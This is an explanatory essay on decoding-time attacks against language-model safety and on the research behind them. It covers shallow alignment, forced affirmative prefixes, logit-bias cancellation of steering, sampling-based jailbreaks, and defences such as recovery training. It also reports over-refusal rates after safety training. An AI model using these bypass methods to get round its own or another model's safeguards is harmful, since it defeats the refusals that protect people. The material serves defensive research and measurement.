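# Can an adversary who controls decoding undo inference-time safety steering?

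## How text is decoded, and who controls it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a score to every fragment that could come next. A separate program uses the scores to pick one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get new scores. Engineers call this picking *decoding*, and the program that does it is the decoding loop.

Companies that build language models want them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. They can train this behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers stored in its network, or leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's behaviour while it runs, which is called inference-time steering. Either way, the answer reaches the reader only through decoding, and the person asking sometimes controls some or all of that process. Whether they can remove the safety behaviour depends on where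 it is implemented and which parts of decoding they control.

### From scores to words

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand. For each token *v* the model outputs a raw score *z*(*v*), the token's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

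p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. No token gets a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose a toy model has only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". When a child asks whether she may open her birthday present early, the model assigns them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

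Before the loop draws a token, it can adjust these numbers with three sampling settings. Temperature divides every logit by a number T. A T below 1 makes the most probable token more likely, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After either cut, the loop rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 100%.

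| Settings | Yes | No | Maybe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1, no cut | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 0.5, no cut | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 2, no cut | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| T = 1, top-k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
| T = 2, top-p = 0.9 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The last two rows differ because temperature conventionally comes before the cuts. At T = 1, "Yes" and "No" together pass 90%, so "Maybe" drops out. At T = 2 they reach only 81%, so "Maybe" stays in. As T approaches zero, the loop always takes the most likely token, which is greedy decoding.

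In one turn of the loop, the program sends the child's question to the model and gets back the logits 2, 1 and 0. With T = 1 and top-k = 2, this leaves "Yes" at 73.1% and "No" at 26.9%. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. If the dart lands at 0.80, it hits "No", because "Yes" covers the line only up to 0.731. The program appends "No" to the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which returns new logits for the next token. The loop repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. At a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" would have covered the line up to 0.881, so the same dart would have hit "Yes" and the rest of the answer would have followed from that word.

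The model computes each set of logits only from the tokens before it, regardless of where those tokens came from. If someone types "Yes" in a position where the decoding loop would have sampled "Yes", the logits for the next token are the same.

### Refusal, and where safety can sit

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model does not reliably refuse requests, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a written refusal (an answer that declines the request), and adjust the weights to make each token of the refusal more probable given the request and the preceding tokens. They do this by minimising the sum of −log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)) over the tokens y(t) of the refusal, where x is the request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training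 examples and the model then gave safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Other methods train on comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the principal one; it rewards the model for answers that human annotators rate highly.

The safety-training method makes a large difference to the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-2-9B on 420 harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, before and after safety training. A judging program classified 72.1% of the answers as harmful before training, 31.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and none after a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused also rose, from 0.4% before training to 36.0% after supervised fine-tuning and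 to 31.6% after the preference method.

A model that scores zero on a test set can still contain the harmful continuation. Training changes token probabilities, mostly those of an answer's first few tokens (a pattern researchers call shallow alignment), and the tokens it makes less likely remain possible choices. Refusals also remain possible when an attack is succeeding. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that the openings of a refusal were still among the top candidate tokens while models were giving in to an attack. The model therefore sets only the probability of a refusal, and the decoding loop determines whether one is produced.

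Training puts safety in the weights, as safeguards "baked into the model parameters" in the words of the *International AI Safety Report*. Safeguards can also be added in the software that runs the model. Activation steering changes the network's activations as it runs, replacing the list of numbers h computed at some layer with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with refusal and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. The decoding loop can also change the logits or probabilities before it draws a token. SafeDecoding does this by making the tokens that a more cautious copy of the model prefers more likely. Filters are separate programs that inspect the request or the finished answer and can block it. As *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out, methods that work on activations or decoding need access to the network's hidden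 states or logits, so whoever installs them must be running the model or have unusually deep access to it.

The toy model illustrates the difference between changing a model's weights and changing its decoding loop. Suppose the parents want the answer to be "No", and set their decoding loop to add 2 to that token's logit. The logits become 2, 3 and 0, and the probability of "No" rises from 24.5% to 70.5%. They could instead retrain the model until it produces those logits without the addition. On the parents' computer, both methods give the same probabilities. But if the child copies the model to her own computer and runs it with an ordinary loop, the retrained model still outputs "No" about 70% of the time, while the other favors "Yes" again, because the added 2 was in the parents' program and not in the file she copied.

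### How much of the process a user can hold

Most published attacks assume the attacker can only submit text. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), for example, the adversary submits a single text prompt and cannot alter the system instructions, change the decoding parameters or inspect the model's intermediate states. According to *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025), real attackers usually have these limits too.

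A user with slightly more control also chooses the sampling settings. On a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines and answers through an interface, these settings are fields in the request, and the provider decides which of them work. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* states that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Kimi, a Chinese provider, lists temperature and top-p as fixed on one of its recent models.

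Some interfaces let the user write the beginning of the answer, called a forced prefix or prefill, and have the model continue from there. (Engineers also use "prefill" for something unrelated, the stage in which the network reads the prompt before producing any text.) *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can supply a prompt and the opening of the answer and receives text back, but cannot see the model's weights, hidden states or probabilities.

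Constraints on tokens can apply to the whole answer, not just its opening. One such constraint is logit bias. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, accepts a number between −100 and 100 for any token and adds it to that token's logit before the next token is drawn. Values near −100 should ban the token, and values near 100 should force it. Another is a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed. The decoding loop excludes every token that would break those rules. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the common programs for running models locally include this feature and that several providers offer it through their interfaces, because it has a legitimate use in producing well-formed code or data. A grammar that requires every answer to start with the same words works as a forced prefix, even if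 the provider offers no feature by that name.

A user who sees the full probabilities at each step, and can have the model continue from any text, can change the decoding rule without permission. The user picks each token by any rule they like and sends the extended text back. Providers therefore tend to show only a few of the probabilities. OpenRouter's interface returns them for at most the twenty most likely tokens.

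Even when an interface withholds probabilities, a user can sometimes recover them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to recover a hidden probability from an interface that offers only greedy decoding, logit bias and the probability of the top token. In the toy case, the interface shows that "Yes" has a probability of 66.5% but doesn't show the probability of "No". The user adds a bias to "No" and searches for the smallest value that makes the loop choose it, halving the interval each time. The switch comes at a bias of 1, so the two logits differ by 1, and the probability of "No" must be 66.5% divided by e, or 24.5%. A user can also estimate probabilities from an interface that returns only text, but this is slower. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* bases its attack on reconstructing the model's probabilities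 from repeated samples. By ordinary statistics, a user who asked the child's question a thousand times and counted the answers would learn the probability of "No" to within about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error).

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* places such models near the open end of a scale that starts with models no outsider can use. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that an open-weight model can run on the user's own machine or in the cloud at an inference provider, often the laboratory that made it. Someone who uses the model through a provider has only the controls the provider grants, and the provider's steering and filters apply. A user who wants more control can download the weights and run the decoding loop themselves, which gives them every control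 described so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call it trivial for a user with access to the model to disable the safety tools that surround it.

Anyone who has the model file can also change the weights. They can retrain the model on harmful examples, or remove the internal direction that carries refusal, a procedure known as abliteration. To compare safety trained into the weights fairly with safety steering applied during decoding, researchers must specify whether the attacker can make such changes. An attacker who controls only decoding is weaker than the one a model with published weights will face.

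### Undoing, bypassing and reversing

People say that an attack "removes" or "breaks" a safety measure to mean quite different things. Undoing steering means switching it off, bypassing it means leaving it on but avoiding its effect, and reversing it means applying it with the opposite sign.

In the toy model, the parents' loop adds 2 to the logit of "No". Undoing the steering removes that 2 and returns "Yes" to 66.5%, its probability before the intervention, but cannot raise it further. Reversing the steering subtracts 2 instead of adding it, so the logits become 2, −1 and 0, and "Yes" rises to 84.4%. The child then has a more permissive model than the one her parents started with. Both attacks require the ability to change the steering itself. Bypassing does not, so it is the option left to users of hosted models.

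Forcing the opening of an answer while the provider's steering still runs is a bypass. The child writes "Yes" as the first word, and the parents' loop takes over from the second, still adding 2 to the logit of "No" at every step. This now has little effect, because "No" is unlikely to follow "Yes". If its logit there is −6, against 2 for a comma, the steering raises it to −4, and its probability goes from about 0.03% to 0.25%. A bypass may not always work this well. Steering that acts on the network's activations at every token, and pushes towards refusing in general instead of towards one word, might still turn the answer into a refusal after the forced opening, in which case the attempt has failed.

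Xu and colleagues apply SafeDecoding only to the first few tokens of an answer, two in their illustration, to save computation and to keep the model from becoming overcautious. If a decoding loop with this two-token limit counts from the start of the answer, a user who forces the first three tokens gets the same output as with the steering off, because the model chooses every later token without steering. This is still a bypass, because the user hasn't changed the provider's program, and the provider can fix it by counting from the first token the model is free to choose. That fix doesn't work against a user who runs their own decoding loop and has deleted the steering from it.

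Logit bias makes the line harder to draw. A user who guesses that the parents add 2 to "No" can request a bias of −2 on the same token and get exactly the unsteered probabilities, or a bias of −4 and get exactly the reversed ones. The output makes it look as if the user undid the steering in the first case and reversed it in the second, but the steering ran as intended both times and the user's bias cancelled or outweighed it. The words "undo" and "reverse" are more useful if they describe the mechanism, because a provider can then see what to close off, which here is the bias field and not anything in the steering code.

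Temperature has a milder effect. If the decoding loop divides the logits by T after the steering has added its 2, the addition shrinks to 2/T, and every other difference between logits shrinks by the same factor. At T = 2, the probability of the steered "No" falls from 70.5% to 54.7%, which is a partial bypass. Negation reversal, which replaces a negative word with its opposite as soon as the model produces it, is also a bypass despite its name, because the steering keeps its sign and the model still produces "No" before the user's program replaces it.

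### Counting successes

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. This definition leaves two choices open, and either can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

One is the number of tries. The rate usually counts requests, not answers, so a single harmful answer among many is enough for a request to count as a success. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that is about 60% over ninety tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that in one well-known comparison, the attack that scored 89% had 392 answers per request to succeed with, while its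 rival, which scored 31%, had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues write its expected value as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successes that the judge labels correctly, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. When α is small, the last term dominates. If no attack succeeds but the judge labels 12% of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is 12%. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In their worked example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because most of its errors are missed successes on the first system and false positives on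 the second.

The crudest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the answer for refusal phrases and count a success if there are none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using both this method and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while the language model gave it 2.7%, the lowest. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 answers had only translated the request back into English. A second experiment used no attack and put each of 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times at an ordinary temperature. Phrase matching found at least one success for every request, the language model for half of them,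 and an informal reading by hand for about 42%. The language model's results seem closer to the truth here, though nobody had validated it for this use. It was also not always the stricter judge, since it gave one storytelling attack a success rate of 37.3% where a specially trained classifier found no successes.

Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six judges against human labels. The best one, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each, marked 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set of answers and 3.9% on another. Its designers also built the first set, so its result there may be too favourable. A judge that asked a language model for a single overall verdict did worse. On the second set, human labellers rated more than a third of the answers it marked as successes as failures.

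Attacks on decoding are especially prone to fooling a phrase matcher because they interfere with the words it searches for. A forced opening replaces the refusal that would normally begin the answer. Negation reversal rewrites the refusal after the model has produced it. A high temperature can yield garbled text with no refusal in it, and Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent answers among their hundred samples even at the ordinary setting. In each case the matcher can count a success when the user has received nothing useful, so a high success rate for a decoding attack means little unless one knows who or what judged the answers.

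## Why refusal depends on the first words of an answer

A chat model that would refuse a request will often comply if someone else writes the opening of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) traced this to shallow alignment, in which safety training changes next-token probabilities mainly at the first few positions of an answer, enough to start a basic refusal. At later positions, the probabilities stay close to those of the base model, the version before developers train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones.

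A shallow change can pass a safety test because the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a request x and a harmful answer made of tokens h(1), h(2) and so on,

p(h | x) = p(h(1) | x) × p(h(2), h(3), … | x, h(1))

and training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. In the toy model of the birthday present, "Yes" has a probability of 66.5%. Suppose that after "Yes" the model continues with "go ahead" 90% of the time, so that the full permission has a probability of about 60%. If the parents' retraining cuts "Yes" to 1% and touches nothing else, the full permission drops to 0.9%, and anyone who tests the model by asking the question will find it strict. If the child types "Yes" herself, "go ahead" follows 90% of the time, as before.

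### Measuring how deep the training goes

To find out where two versions of a model differ, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a single position it is

KL = Σ p_trained(v) × log(p_trained(v) / p_base(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two versions agree, and it grows as the trained version moves probability onto tokens to which the base model gave low probability. When the parents' retraining raised "No" from 24.5% to 70.5%, "Yes" fell to 26.0% and "Maybe" to 3.5%. With natural logarithms, the terms for "No", "Yes" and "Maybe" are 0.747, −0.244 and −0.033, so the divergence at the first word is about 0.47. In the extreme case of shallow alignment, the two versions agree on every word that follows a typed "Yes", so the divergence along that answer is 0.47, 0, 0, 0.

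Measuring the divergence in practice requires a harmful answer, which a safety-trained model rarely writes. Qi and colleagues therefore had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with its safety training removed answer the 330 harmful requests in a test set named HEx-PHI. They gave the base and safety-trained versions of a model the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then computed the divergence between the two versions at token k. In both model families they tried, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in the later Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

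The KL divergence measures how much the two versions disagree, but not whether the trained one is safer, so interpreting the curve also requires evidence from behaviour.

### What a refusal opening does

Safety-trained models of this generation refuse with stock phrases. On the HEx-PHI benchmark, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and that Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then began the base models' answers with similar phrases and let these models, which have had no safety training, write the rest. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

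| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no forced opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Forcing a base model to begin with a refusal of two to five words therefore lowers its rate of harmful answers most of the way to that of a safety-trained model. This works because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to comply, and the base model learned that pattern from its training text. The strict scoring probably makes all the rates in the table look lower than they should, since a partly harmful answer rated 4 counts as safe, but the same rule applies to every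 row.

Developers can therefore get most of the measurable benefit of safety training by making a few stock openings more likely. The table shows only that this shortcut exists, but the stock phrases and the KL curve are fairly strong evidence that real training works this way.

### Forcing the opening, or retraining it

The same experiment runs in the other direction. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let it continue. With no forced tokens, none of its answers counted as harmful. Five forced tokens raised the rate to 42.1%, ten to 51.5% and forty to 57.0%. Beyond that the rate slipped back, to 47.9% at 160 tokens. Most of the damage comes from the first handful, as the KL curve would lead one to expect. (The next section covers larger tests of forced prefixes, on many more models.)

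An attacker can also rely on random sampling to avoid a refusal. Each sampled answer has some probability of not opening with the stock refusal, and flattening the token probabilities or sampling repeatedly makes such an opening more likely. The model then continues from positions where safety training changed its behavior very little. Qi and colleagues give this explanation for attacks that change the sampling settings.

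Shallow alignment also makes safety behaviour easier to remove by retraining the weights. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so the least likely tokens have the largest loss. A safety-trained model assigns very low probability to a compliant opening but much higher probability to the tokens that follow it, so the first updates mostly affect the opening tokens, where the safety behaviour is concentrated.

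Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal by accident. Harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after ten updates on a dataset for writing database queries, and to 22.1% after ten on a dataset of dialogue summaries. Hundreds of further updates added little. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cause is again the first words of the answer. Chat models begin ordinary answers with stock cheerful phrases, but these datasets go straight to the answer, so training has to make a large change to how answers begin, which may also disturb the refusal phrases.

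They tested their account by protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning. A modified training objective keeps the model close to its original probabilities at the first five tokens and leaves later tokens nearly free. After a full fine-tuning run on the 100 harmful examples, 4.6% of answers were harmful, against 88.9% with the ordinary objective. Weak protection at every position left the rate at 86.2%. Strong protection at every position cut it to 0.5%, but the model could barely learn anything new. After training on school mathematics, it solved 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary objective and 37.4% with only the opening protected. This is good evidence that the safety behaviour depends on the opening tokens. The modified objective is useful as a defence only to a provider who runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because someone who has the model file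 will use the ordinary objective.

### Why training stops after the opening

The usual training methods give a model little practice at refusing partway through an answer. The written refusals used in supervised fine-tuning refuse from the first word, because people don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it produces itself. Once it opens every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what it would do after one. Preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies in the early tokens.

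Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the point about reinforcement learning into a theorem. Suppose a scoring function gives each finished answer a harm score between 0 and 1. After t tokens, let h(t) be the average score over all the ways the model might finish the answer. Young proves that position t's contribution to the training gradient equals the covariance between h(t) and the direction the weights would have to move to make the chosen token more likely. Training therefore adjusts position t only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the answer's expected harm. In the toy model, suppose an answer that starts with "Yes" counts as permission and one that starts with "No" counts as a refusal, whatever comes next. The first word settles the score, so h(t) stops changing and every later position gets a gradient of exactly zero. Young calls the position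 where the score is settled the harm horizon.

The theorem is conditional, and real answers meet its condition only roughly. It is also somewhat circular, because the opening determines the outcome only if the model doesn't change course later, and the model doesn't learn to change course because the outcome is already determined. Young concludes that more data or better optimisation of the same kind will not fix this, and that the objective has to change.

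Supervised fine-tuning needs a separate explanation because its loss includes every token of the refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model learns almost nothing from the late tokens because it already predicts them. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the push on that token's logit is 1 − p. For "No" at 24.5%, the push is 0.755. Once "No" is in place, if the model expects the next word of the refusal with 95% probability, the push is 0.05. On this argument, only the first tokens get a strong push, since base models continue refusals by themselves, as the forced openings showed. On the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the actual next token rises sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But it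 levels off at around 0.5, while their proof assumes values near 1, so the late push is smaller than the early one but far from zero.

Bach and colleagues attribute what they call incomplete learning to a token's distance from the start of the answer. They argue that late tokens depend on a long context, which dilutes the gradient as it passes back through the network. Early tokens are also part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that shape them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own. The researchers looked for signs of incomplete learning in base-favored tokens, which the base model still gives a higher probability than the trained model does. They counted about 45 such tokens at the start of harmful answers and 35 further on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless answers. Most were punctuation, formatting and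 common words, not harmful content. The comparison used the base model of Llama 3.1 and the chat version of the earlier Llama 3, so some of the difference may reflect the change in release rather than the safety training.

Stronger evidence comes from lowering the logits of tokens favored by the base model during decoding. This reduced the success rate of forced four-token openings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The remaining differences between the base and instruct versions therefore matter for safety, though this result doesn't establish why training left them.

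### Training a model to turn back

If models fail to turn back because they have never practised it, the obvious remedy is to give them practice. Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples, each from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to produce the refusal from there by minimising

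−log p(r | x, h(1), …, h(k))

In half the cases k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. A toy example would read "Yes, go ahead and open the No, please wait until Saturday." The refusal starts mid-sentence on purpose, because a forced prefix can end anywhere. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 such triplets, and mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers so that it would keep its other abilities.

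| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| 160 forced tokens | 47.9% | 6.7% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
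| Request disguised as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

For the sampling attack, the researchers drew an answer at each of many settings and kept the most harmful one, so those rates reflect many tries per request. An optimised suffix is a string that a search program adds to the end of a request to make a compliant opening likely. After the training, forced openings, which it imitates, succeed less than 7% of the time. The training gives the smallest proportional reduction against requests disguised as code, which have little to do with how an answer begins. The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam, did not fall. Retraining the weights on harmful examples still worked, raising the rate of harmful answers to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without the training.

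Training on longer recovery examples protects the model against longer forced openings. When the examples contained at most five harmful tokens, attacks that forced five tokens succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but attacks that forced twenty succeeded 30.6% of the time, and forty, 41.8%. When the examples contained up to a hundred harmful tokens, the protection held against 160 forced tokens, so it extends somewhat beyond the lengths used in training.

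Only 256 examples were needed to teach a refusal beginning at the eightieth token, which should have been hard if distance from the start were enough to weaken the training signal. Models seem to learn readily at late positions when the data contain something surprising there. This favours the explanations of Young and of Lyu and colleagues over dilution along a long context, although nobody has tested these explanations against each other directly. So few examples may also have sufficed because the model already detects harm late in an answer but doesn't refuse. In support of this, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if one inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of an answer, the network's internal state at those tokens cleanly separates harmful from harmless text.

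In Young's mathematics, adding a penalty for failing to turn back raises the log-odds of a recovery word, such as the first word of a refusal, by a fixed amount β at each position past the harm horizon. With β = 3, a 1% probability of turning back at a given token rises to 17%, but a 0.01% probability rises to only 0.2%. Young notes that the penalty needed may become impractically large deep inside a harmful answer, and that turning back everywhere pulls the model further from its base version, which may reduce its fluency or knowledge.

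The recovery examples also leave a gap. They begin harmfully and turn to refusal, but a user who can write the opening of an answer can also write a refusal that turns harmful partway through. Lyu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal. After further training on ordinary refusals only, the model continued harmfully in 76.6% of cases when the passage was 25 tokens long. Training on recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed cut this to 18.4%, compared with 3.8% for a forced opening of the same length. At 100 tokens, the rates were 34.3% for inserted passages and 20.9% for forced openings. Training on inserted passages lowered the 34.3% to 5.9% and left the 20.9% about the same. A later attack, described in the section on sampling settings, defeats deep alignment altogether by choosing unlikely tokens.

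### Newer models

The models in these experiments are small, with seven billion parameters or slightly more. They are also old (Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the Gemma versions from 2024), so developers have had time to respond.

Among small open-weight models, they had not done so by 2025. Bach and colleagues applied one forced-opening attack, with long openings written for each request, to four models. It succeeded 23.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B, so the newer models did much worse than the oldest. Of 384 answers from the Qwen-3 model, 145 contained explicit reasoning about safety, and 136 of those were harmful anyway. (The rates are comparable with one another but not with those of Qi and colleagues or of Lyu and colleagues, who got quite different baselines from versions of the same Llama 2 model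 with other openings.)

When a model reasons before answering, it is unclear whether refusal depends on the first words of the reasoning or of the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks how strongly a model's internal state points towards refusal at each step. In some reasoning models, this signal drops around the first generated token, where the reasoning begins, and on harmful requests the drop is associated with unsafe behaviour. One of the models showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop alone does not reliably indicate unsafe behaviour.

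In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) still treat alignment as shallow and make use of that shallowness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. The effect of the training, measured by KL divergence, spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply, rather than being concentrated in the opening tokens. Forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time even before training, much as a refusal opening did with the base models of Llama 2 and Gemma. Forcing it to "comply" also produced unsafe replies, though training made this harder. The method did well against the multi-turn attacks it was built for, but it was not built for a user who can write part of the answer, and such a user could also write the decision.

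Some research has looked at whether safety is also concentrated in a few parts of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites findings that 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) mediate safety in Llama models, and that 5% of neurons can account for over 90% of the causal effect. Such concentration matters most to an attacker who edits the weights.

Hosted models look better on a related test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model drops a course of misaligned action that someone else has begun in its name. GPT-5.2 did so about 94% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the result better than size did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger but older than Claude 4.5 Haiku, dropped the misaligned action about 76% of the time. Few models pointed out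 that the earlier steps had been wrong, and most did so less than 10% of the time. Dropping a bad course of action requires the same ability to depart from existing text as refusing a harmful request after a forced opening, though the two tasks differ. Outsiders can't measure whether these models are deeply aligned in the sense of Qi and colleagues, because the KL curve requires the base model and its full probabilities, and the providers publish neither.

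## Forced affirmative prefixes

With a forced prefix, the user writes the first words of the answer and the model writes the rest. Normally the decoding loop draws the first token y(1) from the probabilities p(· | x), where x is the request, then draws the second from p(· | x, y(1)), and so on. When the user fixes the first k tokens, f(1) to f(k), the loop starts drawing at position k + 1:

y(k+1) ~ p(· | x, f(1), …, f(k)), where ~ means "drawn from"

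The weights, request and sampling settings stay the same, and the model continues from the forced tokens as it would from tokens it had generated itself.

To see how much difference this makes, let A stand for an answer that opens affirmatively. The overall probability of compliance is then

p(comply) = p(A) × p(comply | A) + (1 − p(A)) × p(comply | not A)

Suppose the parents have retrained their toy model so that only 1% of its answers about the birthday present open affirmatively. Of those, 80% go on to give permission, as do 1% of the rest. Total compliance is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. If the child forces an affirmative opening, p(A) becomes 1 and compliance rises to 80%, about 45 times as high. This is a small example of shallow alignment, because the retraining lowered p(A) but barely changed p(comply | A).

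The 80% in this example is an average over all the affirmative openings the model might produce. The child has to pick one opening, which may do better or worse than the average.

The calculation also holds only for a single request. Across many requests, those that sometimes get an affirmative opening tend to be the mild ones. Suppose half of the child's requests are mild. These get an affirmative opening 2% of the time, and permission follows in 80% of those cases. The other half are serious and almost never get an affirmative opening, but if she forces one, permission follows 40% of the time. Someone who studied only unforced affirmative openings would see permission follow 80% of the time, but forcing the opening on every request would get permission only 60% of the time. Researchers therefore have to test forced prefixes directly.

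### Asking for an opening and imposing one

A user who controls only the prompt can ask the model to begin its answer with an affirmative prefix. This raises p(A), but the model can decline. If asking raised p(A) from 1% to 25% in the toy model, total compliance would reach about 21%, far short of 80%.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested 32 harmful requests with an added instruction to open the reply enthusiastically. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. GPT-4's rate was 6% when the instruction asked for a neutral greeting instead, and 3% with no attack, so the affirmative content mattered. They attribute the result to the model following the instruction about the opening, because its training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions, and then continuing with the harmful answer, because refusals seldom follow enthusiastic agreement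 in the text it learned from. Forcing the opening removes the need for the model to follow that instruction, which Claude v1.3 had declined to do.

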